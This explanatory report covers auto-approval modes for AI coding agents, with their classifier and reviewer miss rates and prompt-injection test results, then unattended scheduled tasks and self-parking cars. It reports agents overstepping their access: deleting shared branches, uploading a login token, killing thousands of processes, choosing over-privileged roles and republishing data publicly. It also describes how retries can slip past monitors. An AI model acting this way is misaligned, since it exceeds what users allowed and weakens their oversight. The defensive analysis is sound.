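Suppose no saved rule covers that command. It isn't a read or a file edit, so it goes to the classifier. The fast filter flags it, and the reasoning stage compares the deletion with the request. The user did not name any branches and may have meant only the ones on their own computer. The deletion would also be hard to reverse, so the classifier blocks it.

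The agent receives the reason and can ask the user what to delete. If the user replies "delete the branches login-test and old-header from the server", the classifier should allow those two deletions, because the message names both the action and its targets. It should still block the deletion of a third branch that the agent considers equally old.

### Error rates and the second stage

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

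| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage lowers the catch rate because it reviews only the actions the fast filter has flagged. It can only lift blocks, so any mistake it makes about a dangerous action lets that action through. But it also removes most of the unnecessary blocks. The table implies that it released about 95% of the ordinary actions the filter had flagged, compared with 11% of the overreaching ones and 4% of the leaks.

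Without the reasoning stage, auto mode would interrupt people much more often. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after blocking 20 actions in a session. At the 8.5% false-positive rate without the reasoning stage, harmless actions alone would reach that limit after about 235 actions on average. At the 0.4% rate with it, reaching the limit would take about 5,000.

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is an overreach, then out of 10,000 actions the full classifier would correctly block about 8 and wrongly block about 40. A user who sees mostly mistaken blocks could easily start overriding them by habit, much as people approve prompts.

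The classifier's 17% miss rate matters most for everyday use because it comes from cases where the agent was trying to help, though there were only 52 of them. In Anthropic's later tester study, the classifier caught 89% of the planted commands. This doesn't show an improvement over the earlier 83% catch rate, because the commands were different.

### Why it misreads consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes waiting for review), and the agent then force-pushes, replacing the history on the server with its own version. The request is related to the action, but it doesn't authorise overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as permission for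 a similar one.

This problem is hard to fix because the classifier also relies on the user's messages to avoid blocking work the user requested. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Users can help by being specific when they approve a blocked action. Anthropic says "you can force-push" should not clear a block, because the user has to name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier should enforce them until the user lifts them. But long sessions are periodically summarised to save space, and a limit can disappear if the summary omits it. A deny rule is safer for limits that must last the whole session.

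### What happens after a block

The agent normally keeps working after a block. Claude Code tells it to find a safer approach and not to work around the restriction, so a mistaken block may require only one extra attempt. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and let the agent retry one.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve further actions. Approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on. Users can't change either limit. If the classifier doesn't return a usable result, Claude Code denies the action. Runs with no user present have to handle repeated blocks differently.

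When an agent's action fails, its next attempt can be more dangerous. In an incident described by Anthropic, an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. The original upload had failed rather than been blocked, but an agent looking for a way around a block could make the same kind of mistake. The classifier therefore has to review each new attempt from scratch.

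At Gusto, a payroll company, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions after mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down. The evidence would be stronger if Gusto had reported how many blocks were justified.

### What auto mode will not approve

A user who replaces the built-in list, instead of adding to it, loses the hard denies described earlier, such as the ban on sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Developers cannot remove rules that an administrator has set centrally, so an organisation that depends on this ban should set it there.

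Claude Code does not send some other decisions to the classifier. It shows the two-minute prompt described earlier when it recognises that a command would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. An ask rule always produces a prompt, and some connected tools require a person's answer every time. These are the best places to keep prior approval. However, ask rules match the wording of a command, so they can miss the same action written another way.

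A much longer list covers actions that the classifier blocks unless the user specifically requests them. It includes production releases, mass deletion of cloud storage, granting access rights, merging code that no human has approved, and disabling a test that protects security. An assessor should not record these actions as forbidden, because one sufficiently specific message from the user or an exception the user has saved can clear the block.

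### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in late March 2026 as an optional research preview on its Team plan. The company recommended using it in isolated environments because the classifier could still allow risky actions. By June, customers who ran Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services could also turn it on.

On 14 August, auto mode began rolling out as the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to choose it. According to *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a beginner's guide in Chinese, an update on 25 September extended the change to every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, also lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

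Enterprise users now start in auto mode by default. Administrators can set a different starting mode or turn auto mode off. Manual mode is the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and for most non-interactive runs. Older versions of the software keep their earlier defaults, so employees of the same company may start in different modes.

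On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before the change reached their organisations. Anthropic notes that the safety data in its August announcement apply specifically to Claude Code. Some reasons for trusting the mode in Claude Code may not apply to the other apps either, since a person using an assistant to edit documents may have no version control.

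Company policies can fall behind such changes. Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, points out in InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* that the AI is now the approver as well as the actor, while most governance documents "still name a human there".

### Codex: Auto-review and Full Access

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs by default in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. In this mode, Codex can read files, edit those in the workspace and run commands inside the sandbox, but it has no network access. It needs the user's approval to go beyond these limits.

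Under Auto-review, a second agent, rather than the user, decides whether to approve requests to act outside the sandbox. The sandbox itself stays the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In the default mode, a person would have had to review all 720 requests.

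A reviewer's performance on dangerous requests matters more than its approval rate, because a careless reviewer could approve 99% of requests just as a careful one could. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt injection rate fell to 90.2% when the tests included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer let most of these through because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. These rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 83% on overeager actions, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

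The two companies also give their reviewers different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent receives the main agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore check who owns a job before letting the main agent cancel it, which Anthropic's classifier often can't do. But OpenAI's reviewer also reads more text that an attacker or the main agent could have shaped, and OpenAI's testers found cases in which someone could mislead it into approving a command.

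Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or 10 denials in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the retry still goes through review. The reviewer can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Full Access removes the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI has trained the model to follow its policies, but nothing on the computer enforces them. Trębacz and colleagues worry that frequent approval prompts push users into this mode. They found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had a rule allowing any command that begins with "python", and such a command can run almost any program.

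### How the modes compare

Other coding products let users avoid approval prompts. Cursor, like Anthropic and OpenAI, has introduced software that reviews its agent's actions. Visual Studio Code's "Allow all" option has no such reviewer. Claude Code also has a bypassPermissions mode, which skips nearly all checks, and a stricter dontAsk mode, which needs no classifier.

| Mode | What runs without review | What checks the rest | What remains blocked or needs a person |
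|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reads, ordinary project edits, narrow allow rules | Classifier | Hard denies and deny rules; ask rules bring a prompt |
| Claude Code, dontAsk | Actions that need no approval in Manual mode or that a rule allows | Fixed rules | Anything that would otherwise bring a prompt |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | Very little | Deny rules; prompts for ask rules and deleting critical folders |
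| Codex, Auto-review | Actions inside the sandbox | Reviewing agent | Requests that the reviewer denies; some app permissions need the user |
| Codex, Full Access | Everything | Only the model's training | Nothing that the environment enforces |
| Visual Studio Code, Allow all | Every tool call | No confirmation step | No action needs the user's confirmation |

All six are auto-execution modes, but they need different oversight. A company could reasonably use dontAsk for a fixed overnight job whose permitted actions it can list in advance. Exploratory work would soon require actions that aren't on the list, so a mode with a reviewer is more practical. Anthropic recommends bypassPermissions only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host computer.

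### Prompt-injection tests

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code and Codex in 72 prompt-injection scenarios. The testers ran each scenario ten times and counted an attack as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could have harmed a real user, such as leaking data or committing fraud.

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
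| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypassPermissions (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access | 19.03% |

Attacks succeeded about 69% less often under Auto-review than under Full Access, which suggests that the reviewing agent gave real protection. What auto mode adds to Claude Code is much harder to judge from these results, because fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeded even without its checks, which left the classifier with almost nothing to catch. The models themselves seem to account for most of the difference between the two products.

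A result of zero also leaves some uncertainty. If all 720 attempts on a model had been independent, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.4%. But the attempts were ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios, and if repetitions of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the limit is closer to 4%. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, not against any of the models tested, so an attacker who prepares for a particular product might do better.

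Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?* reports that in August 2026 a security blog demonstrated a successful attack on Claude Code in auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after Trajectory Labs ran its tests, so the Codex figures may be out of date.

### Classifier or sandbox

A classifier labels an action as acceptable or unacceptable, while a sandbox restricts what the action can affect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) presents limiting the possible damage as an alternative to human supervision of the agent's behaviour. The table compares a classifier with a sandbox that blocks network access and lets commands change files only in the project folder.

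| Proposed command | Sandbox | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Delete branches on the server after a vague request | Stops it | Should block it |
| Delete the same branches after the user names them | Stops it | Should allow it |
| Send a password to an unknown website | Stops it | Should block it |
| Discard uncommitted work in the project folder | Allows it | Should block it |

The sandbox treats the vague request and the specific one the same way because its rules don't depend on what the user wants. This makes it predictable, and nobody can get an exception through persuasion. It is also inconvenient, since someone has to open access for each legitimate task that needs the network. If they open access to the code server, the sandbox no longer prevents the agent from deleting the wrong branches there.

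A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and connections to outside services run outside it. By default, the agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission checks, though a strict setting prevents this. An assessor who finds the sandbox enabled still has to check which tools it covers.

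Sandboxes and reviewers work well together. With Claude Code's sandbox on, commands have no network access by default. In auto mode, the agent lists the websites a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. If the classifier approves, Claude Code opens those sites for that command alone. Codex relies on the sandbox for most cases and sends only the exceptions to a reviewer. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox's limits, for example by adding a folder they often use, instead of making the reviewer more lenient.

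In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes 100 overreaching commands, 60 of which need the network or files outside the project. A sandbox that blocks both would stop those 60, and a classifier with an 83% catch rate would stop 83 of the 100. Together they would stop about 93, if the classifier's misses were spread evenly and nobody opened the sandbox for any of these commands. The remaining seven could damage only the project folder, so frequent commits and a backup that the agent can't reach would limit the loss.

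## Background and scheduled agent tasks

A *background task* is agent work that runs while the user is away, whether the user, a schedule or an event started it. Auto mode relies partly on the user being available, because it asks them what to do after repeated blocks. If nobody replies, the software can refuse the action, wait, end the run or go ahead. Claude Code has used all four approaches.

| Response | Example in Claude Code | Cost |
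|---|---|---|
| Refuse and carry on | A non-interactive run denies any action that still needs approval | Later steps may depend on the missing one |
| Wait | A cloud scheduled task stops at a prompt until someone opens the run | The work is late and may be half finished |
| End the run | In early 2026, repeated blocks ended a non-interactive run | The harmless work that remained is lost too |
| Go ahead | A non-interactive run in auto mode reads files outside the project folder without the usual first-time prompt | Nobody makes the decision that the prompt was for |

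In March 2026, Anthropic's rule was to end a run with no user interface once the classifier had blocked too many actions. Under the current rule, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

Letting an agent continue after a block keeps a few mistaken blocks from ending a long job, but it also gives a misguided agent more attempts. Suppose an agent keeps trying versions of a dangerous action, and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one, the rate at which it missed real overreach in Anthropic's March tests. The chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. The real increase is probably smaller, because the classifier is likely to judge similar attempts alike and Claude Code instructs the agent not to work around a block.

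For scheduled jobs, Anthropic offers a setting that denies any action that would require an approval prompt. The agent receives a message that nobody can approve the action, so retrying is pointless. The run's output can list the denials for someone to read later.

Even a reasonable permission prompt, which an attentive user could answer in seconds, can hold up an overnight job until morning. On 3 November 2026, Claude Code began asking before it sent a user's account email address over the network. Six days later, Anthropic changed the check to refuse a narrower set of commands without asking, so that scheduled runs would no longer stop there.

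The best response to a blocked action depends on what comes next in the task. If a task copies old invoices to an archive and then deletes the originals, it should stop when the software blocks the copy, because continuing would destroy the only version. If the software blocks a chat message announcing that the work is finished, the task can continue. The task can wait for an answer when a delay does little harm and the facts won't change in the meantime, but a list of files to delete made at 2 a.m. may be wrong by 9 a.m.

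### What the user approves in advance

Claude Code and ChatGPT can start work on a schedule or after an event. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent that runs on GitHub's servers, can work in the background after a developer assigns it a task.

| Task | What the user approves at the start | What runs alone | Access | Where a person looks again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud task, started by a clock or a code change | Prompt, trigger, repositories, connected services, network access | Whatever the classifier allows, including changes in connected services | The user's GitHub identity and linked accounts | The run's transcript, the proposed code and any waiting prompt |
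| ChatGPT scheduled task | Instructions and schedule | Searches, summaries and any actions the app permissions allow | The user's connected apps | The Scheduled page, or a paused task that needs approval |
| ChatGPT task started by a new email | Trigger, condition, instructions and access to the mail account | The same, whenever a matching email arrives | The user's Gmail account and other connected apps | The same |
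| Copilot cloud agent | The coding task | Work on a separate branch | One repository | Review before merging |

In Claude Code, the saved prompt tells the agent what to do but does not count as consent to particular actions during a run. Anthropic explains that the trigger shows only that an authorised session stored the prompt earlier. A line in the prompt such as "you may force-push to the release branch" therefore can't clear a block, although the same words could if a user typed them during the run. Some legitimate tasks will stall as a result, but a prompt saved months earlier will not authorise an irreversible action.

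When a request from another program includes text, such as the details of a server alert, Claude Code also labels that text as untrusted. It tells the agent not to follow instructions in the text unless the saved prompt allows it.

A task can start with much more access than it needs. A cloud task that only needs to read code may also be able to post in the company chat under the user's name, because it starts with access to all the user's connected services. Since November 2026, Anthropic has warned users when a task they create from the command line receives services they did not ask for, but users still have to remove those services themselves.

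Users may not create every task themselves. OpenAI says that connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update task. A summary of someone's own spending is fairly harmless, but an inventory that relies on users to report the tasks they set up would miss this task.

### Code changes proposed overnight

Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of a task that takes the top bug from a team's list at 2 a.m., attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. Anthropic also reports that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, has research agents that work overnight and have finished pull requests ready for review by morning.

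In the best-established design for unattended work, the developer approves the scope beforehand, the software limits what the agent can do during the run, and a person reviews the result afterward. The agent's work stays on a separate branch until someone merges it, so the agent can build on a mistake for hours without changing the software that customers use.

Copilot cloud agent can access only the repository where it is working, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*. It can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. If a repository requires approvals before a merge, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who requested the work, so someone else must approve the merge.

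GitHub also holds back automated workflows on the agent's changes by default. These workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets, so an unreviewed change could otherwise do harm before anyone merged it.

The limits on Claude Code's cloud tasks depend more on the task's owner. These tasks push to branches whose names begin with "claude/" unless the prompt directs them elsewhere. GitHub protection rules can block a push to the main branch, but the tasks run on Anthropic's servers with the owner's GitHub access, so a rule that the owner can bypass does not stop them. A senior administrator's task may therefore have weaker limits than the same task set up by a new employee.

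The morning review also needs enough time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect. At that pace, reviewing ten overnight pull requests would take 1 hour 48 minutes. A team with half an hour for review should limit the task to two or three open pull requests, and set it to skip a night if nobody has reviewed the previous ones.

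A green status in the run history can't replace this review, because Claude Code marks a run as "Succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure, even if the agent never completed the work. Anthropic advises opening the transcript, which shows blocked network requests and unfinished steps.

### Results that take effect at once

Coding agents can work overnight because a person can review their proposed changes before merging them. An email takes effect once the agent sends it, so the customer may have read it by the time the user sees it in the morning. Payments and permanent deletions have the same problem, since reviewing them later can find damage but not prevent it.

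Many tasks produce some results that people can undo and some that they can't. One of Anthropic's examples is a task that labels new bug reports each weeknight, assigns them to people and posts a summary in the team's chat. Someone can correct a label in the morning, but if the summary included a confidential detail, deleting the message won't make colleagues who read it forget it.

It is often possible to create the missing intermediate state:

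- The agent drafts an email, and a person sends it.
- The agent prepares a payment in the bank's queue, and a person with signing rights releases it.
- The agent moves files to a holding folder, and a separate process empties the folder after 30 days.

The agent must be unable to complete the last step. If it is told to write drafts but can also send them, only its instructions prevent it from sending. The waiting period must also include a time when someone will check the agent's work. A 30-second "undo send" button helps a person who has just noticed a mistake, but not someone who is asleep.

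Some actions can't wait until morning for approval. A customer who reports a stolen card at midnight needs the card blocked immediately. A company can automate the block, because staff can lift it the next day, and leave any refund for a person to approve. If an urgent action is also irreversible, the company needs someone on duty who can approve it.

### When consent goes out of date

A person approves a scheduled task once, but it may run hundreds of times. Meanwhile, the project may end, the task's owner may change jobs, or the folder it reads may start to hold customer data. Copies make tasks harder to track. OpenAI lets users share a ChatGPT task so that others can schedule their own version, and deleting the shared link does not stop those versions.

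The model a scheduled task uses can also change. In November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code users' saved choice of one model to a newer one, immediately on some plans and after the organisation allowed it on others. If this happens to a scheduled task, the owner's original test no longer shows how the task will behave, even if the newer model is better.

Some products already limit how long a task can run:

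| Limit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring tasks inside a Claude Code session expire after seven days | Forgotten tasks | Anything that goes wrong in the first week |
| One-off Claude Code tasks turn themselves off after running | Accidental repeats | A single harmful run |
| ChatGPT monitoring tasks can stop when a condition is met | Tasks that have achieved their purpose | Purposes that end in some other way |
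| ChatGPT may pause inactive tasks | Tasks nobody uses | Busy tasks that nobody needs |

The seven-day limit exists to bound "how long a forgotten loop can run", according to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*. It does not apply to desktop or cloud scheduled tasks, which Anthropic recommends for longer-lasting work. These are the tasks owners are most likely to forget, so a company may need to set its own expiry dates for them.

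The best expiry interval depends on how much harm an outdated task could do. If a task's purpose could end at any time, the task runs an average of 45 days too long with a 90-day expiry, compared with 15 days with a 30-day expiry. Renewing 20 tasks at five minutes each takes about 20 hours a year with the shorter interval, instead of 7. The extra work is worthwhile for a task that contacts customers but probably not for one that summarises the news.

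Expiry dates can't stop a task that goes wrong before they take effect, so tasks also need limits on each run. ChatGPT allows event-triggered tasks to run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day, counted across all of a user's tasks. The daily limit adds no protection, since 30 runs an hour for 24 hours is exactly 720. Neither limit restricts what a run does, so a task that sent five messages per run could send 3,600 in a day without exceeding either.

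A better limit counts whatever could do harm, such as messages sent, records changed or money spent, and is set somewhat above the normal amount. A task that usually changes 40 records a night could stop at 80, which leaves room for a busy day but prevents the task from changing 4,000 records because of a faulty instruction. Spending needs its own cap. Claude Code rejects further runs when the owner reaches a subscription limit, but if the organisation has turned on usage credits, the runs can continue at extra cost.

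Any change to a task's instructions, accounts, recipients, model or owner should require renewed approval, even if the expiry date is months away. The renewal request should show what the task did recently and which powers it used. Users would probably click a button labeled only "Continue?" out of habit, as they do with permission prompts. If nobody renews the task, it should stop without a final run.

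### Incidents inside Anthropic

Anthropic's internal incident log includes the incident behind the earlier "clean up old branches" example, in which an agent deleted shared branches. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness and does not say whether anyone was watching, so they are evidence of what an agent may do with broad access but not of the effect of leaving it unsupervised.

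The agents evidently had more access than their tasks required, or at least more than their users meant them to use. Anthropic later built auto mode to block such actions. For an overnight task, removing the access would be more reliable.

Auto mode has since stopped other actions before they did damage. Anthropic reports that during a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

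After these blocks, the agent either found a safer approach or checked with the user. The agent can't check with the user at night, so an unattended version of these tasks would need a rule for when to give up. The billing task could end there, since nobody is likely to need the new access before morning. The long session is harder, because stopping it halfway could leave some jobs running and others not.

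### A nightly inbox-sorting task

In this invented example, a manager receives about 120 emails between 6 p.m. and 5 a.m. About 60 are newsletters and automatic notices, and ten need a routine reply. The manager wants an agent to sort the mail before work.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Sort overnight mail and draft routine replies |
| Start | 5 a.m. on weekdays; skip the run if it can't start by 6 a.m. |
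| Allowed | Read new mail, add labels, move newsletters and notices to a "Sorted overnight" folder, write drafts |
| Not allowed | Send, forward, delete, open links, change mail settings |
| Never moved | Mail from listed customers, banks and lawyers |
| Access | One mailbox, with no web access and no other apps |
| Limits per run | 100 messages moved, 15 drafts, $2 of computing |
| If an action needs approval | Refuse it, leave the message in the inbox and go on to the next |
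| If a limit is reached or the connection fails | End the run and report it |
| Review | The manager checks the list of moved messages and each draft by 9:30 a.m. |
| Expiry | 90 days, or any change of instructions, access, model or owner |

The start rule matters if the task runs on the manager's own computer. Anthropic warns that a local Claude Code task scheduled for 9 a.m. may run at 11 p.m. if the computer was asleep all day. A late sorting run could move messages while the manager is reading them.

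Refusing and carrying on works here because the emails are independent. If the agent can't label one, it can still sort the next. The task starts on a schedule because running it for every new email would produce the same drafts but spread the review across the day.

The manager has to withhold permission to send as well as ban sending in the prompt. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* includes a clear example of such a prompt, which tells ChatGPT to prepare meeting briefs "without sending messages or changing events". If the mail service grants drafting and sending together, the company could put a small program between the agent and the mailbox that passes on only the permitted requests.

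The access limits also protect against malicious emails. OpenAI warns that malicious content can trick an agent into disclosing private information, and recommends disabling apps that a task does not need. Anyone can email the manager, so the agent will eventually read a malicious message. Because it cannot send mail or reach the web, it has few ways to leak private information.

Checking 60 moved messages at three seconds each takes three minutes, and reading ten drafts at a minute each takes ten, so the review takes 13 minutes. Doing the whole job by hand would take about 40 minutes, at five seconds to sort each email and three minutes to write each reply. The task therefore saves about 27 minutes a day if the manager does the review.

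Mistakes will still get through. If the agent wrongly moves 1% of the messages it files, that is about 13 a month. A manager who notices half of them in the morning list will miss six or seven. A manager can tolerate missing a conference invitation but not a legal deadline, so mail from listed senders always stays in the inbox.

The morning report should also account for every message. If 120 arrived, it might show 60 moved, 58 left in place and 2 that the agent could not process. The totals should come from the mail service, because an agent that missed a message would also leave it out of its own count. If no report arrives, the manager should assume the task failed and check the inbox by hand.

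OpenAI advises running a task once in an ordinary chat and correcting the result before scheduling it. One night's mail is a small sample, so the manager could limit the agent to adding labels for the first two weeks, then allow it to move messages if the labels were right. Sending replies automatically would be a new feature that needs its own assessment, even if the manager had sent every draft unchanged for months.

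## Parking with nobody in the car

Checking a self-parking car's work afterwards, as someone might check an agent's overnight drafts, is too late to prevent a collision. Either somebody has to watch the empty car and be able to stop it, or its maker has to limit where it drives enough that nobody needs to watch it. Tesla relies on live supervision for Summon, while Bosch and Mercedes-Benz relied on tight limits for their valet parking at Stuttgart Airport. The Chinese carmaker BYD has promised to pay for the damage if its automated parking goes wrong.

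### What a Summon user has to do

Tesla uses the name Summon for two functions. Dumb Summon moves the car straight into or out of a space. Actually Smart Summon steers around obstacles to reach the user or a point the user picks on a map.

Tesla's limits keep the car close to the user. The phone must be within about 85 metres of the car to start a session. Beyond that distance, the car slows to 5 km/h, then pauses at 100 metres and ends the session at 105. A session also ends after 7.5 minutes or 475 metres of travel. Tesla intends Actually Smart Summon only for private car parks and driveways where the surroundings are "familiar and predictable", and the feature does not work on public roads.

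A user who is close to the car may still not have a good view of it. Tesla's manual lists a clear line of sight as a condition for using Summon in one place but only recommends it in another. Even with a clear line of sight, a person 80 metres away would struggle to see a short bollard beside the bumper. The phone app shows some of the car's camera feeds, but the cameras have blind spots near the front wings, so a user who relies on the app can't see some of the obstacles that the car can't detect.

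The car also takes a moment to stop after the user releases the button, and a poor phone connection can lengthen the delay. Tesla therefore tells users to anticipate obstacles that the car may miss, which is hard to do while carrying shopping.

### The US investigation

On 6 January 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened investigation PE24033 into about 2,585,000 Teslas. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency opened the case because of one complaint about a crash under Actually Smart Summon and at least three similar media reports. It also had 12 complaints about an older version, Smart Summon. Several users said they had too little time to prevent the crash by watching the car directly or releasing the button. Tesla had reported none of these crashes under a federal order that covers publicly accessible roads.

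NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026, having counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and no injuries. Of the incidents, 142 came from Tesla's own data. No crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a car needing a tow. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), reports incidents in "a fraction of 1%" of millions of sessions, which is too vague to serve as an incident rate.

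Almost all the incidents happened when the car or the user failed to detect or respond to something nearby, typically early in a session. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards. Early in a session, a car may be reversing out of a tight space, and at 5 km/h it covers 60 centimetres in 0.43 seconds. Few people could notice the danger and release the button that fast, and the car would still need a moment to stop.

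Other users had a warning but did not act on it. In the two snow crashes described earlier, the app showed that something was blocking the camera. In another incident, the car failed to yield to a gate arm across a garage exit, and the user did not stop the car. NHTSA does not explain why these users did nothing. A better picture in the app would not have helped if they were looking away. If they expected the car to brake by itself, Tesla would need to correct that expectation.

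These figures can't show how often supervision worked. A user who stopped the car in time probably had nothing to report, so the count consists mainly of cases where supervision failed.

### What Tesla changed

Tesla sent owners six software updates during the investigation:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Two updates to detect blocked cameras |
| 20 and 30 January 2025 | Two updates to reduce missed blockages from snow or condensation |
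| 6 February 2025 | A better response to moving gates |
| 20 November 2025 | Extra object detection from a separate neural network |

All six updates improved what the car detects or how it responds. NHTSA's summary mentions no update that gave users a fuller view of the surroundings, although it identifies their limited view as a problem. Improving the car first was reasonable, because an automatic camera check works even when the user is looking elsewhere. But Tesla classes Summon as Level 2, so it still depends on a supervisor who may not be able to see an obstacle.

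NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect, and that it could act again. The investigation is good evidence that the known crashes were minor, but it did not establish that a person with a phone can reliably supervise an empty car.

### Valet parking at Stuttgart Airport

Bosch and Mercedes-Benz designed their parking system so that the driver can leave the car. Germany's motor transport authority approved it for commercial use in November 2022, under a 2021 law that permits Level 4 driving. The approval covered one garage at Stuttgart Airport, P6, which the parking company APCOA runs. Mercedes-Benz (2022) called it the world's first approval of a Level 4 parking function for commercial use.

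Bosch's *World first* describes how a customer uses the service. The driver books a space in an app, leaves the car in a marked drop-off area and starts the parking manoeuvre once everyone has got out. The system checks that the route is clear and the other technical conditions are met. The app then notifies the driver that the garage's equipment has taken control, after which the driver can leave. Sensors in the garage monitor the route and send guidance to the car, which steers and brakes accordingly. The car can use the ramps between floors and returns to a pick-up area when the driver calls it.

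The system therefore does most of what a Summon user has to do:

| The supervisor's job | How the Stuttgart system handles it |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the place is suitable | The authority approved this garage in advance |
| Check that the car can set off safely | The system checks the route before it takes control |
| Watch for obstacles | Sensors in the garage monitor the route and its surroundings |
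| Stop the car | The car brakes for an obstacle and waits until the route is clear |

The system can park a car with nobody in it because its operating conditions are narrow. Engineers can study every ramp and pillar in one garage and place sensors where a car's own cameras would have a poor view. They could not do this for every private car park in the United States. The system still has to detect people walking through the P6 garage, but the engineers already know the building's layout.

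Customers can use the feature in very few places, and each additional garage needs its own sensors, which somebody has to buy and maintain. At launch, it worked only with certain S-Class and EQS models built since July 2022. Carsifu's *Seven Mercedes-Benz models ready for highly automated and driverless parking* later reported that seven models were ready for it.

### Whether the Stuttgart service still runs

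It is unclear whether customers can still use the service. Stuttgart Airport's *Parking* lists P6 as an open, short-term car park but does not mention driverless parking. APCOA's *P6 Stuttgart Airport* lists services including lifts, video surveillance and help with starting a car, but not valet parking. Customers book the service through a Mercedes app, so these pages might omit it even if it is available. Buyers interested in the feature may want to ask Mercedes-Benz or APCOA before relying on it.

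The garage may also change. Flughafen Stuttgart's *Neubau Smart Battery Park (SBP)* (2025) is a tender notice for the facade design of a new P6 garage. The contract is due to run from December 2025 to November 2029. If the new building replaces the old one, the layout and sensors that the approval depended on will be gone. The operator would then need to show that the system is safe in the new building, even if the cars and their software stay the same.

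Bosch said in 2022 that it planned to equip several hundred garages worldwide within a few years, but its announcement named only P6 as a commercial site. The Mercedes-Benz Museum in Stuttgart had hosted the system since 2019 under a special permit that covered development vehicles but not customers' own cars. The plan is therefore not evidence that the service is available outside P6.

### The EU's rules for valet parking

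In March 2026, the EU made it easier to sell automated valet parking systems. Carmakers had been limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle. The European Commission lifted that limit for automated valet parking and added technical requirements for it.

The EU's definition of automated valet parking now covers vehicles with an automated driving feature for parking within set operating conditions. The feature may rely entirely on the car or use equipment in the garage, so a system like the one in Stuttgart can qualify. Tesla classes Summon as a driver-assistance feature that needs a supervisor, so under that classification it does not qualify.

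The requirements cover much of what a supervisor would otherwise do:

- The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a lower limit if the place requires one.
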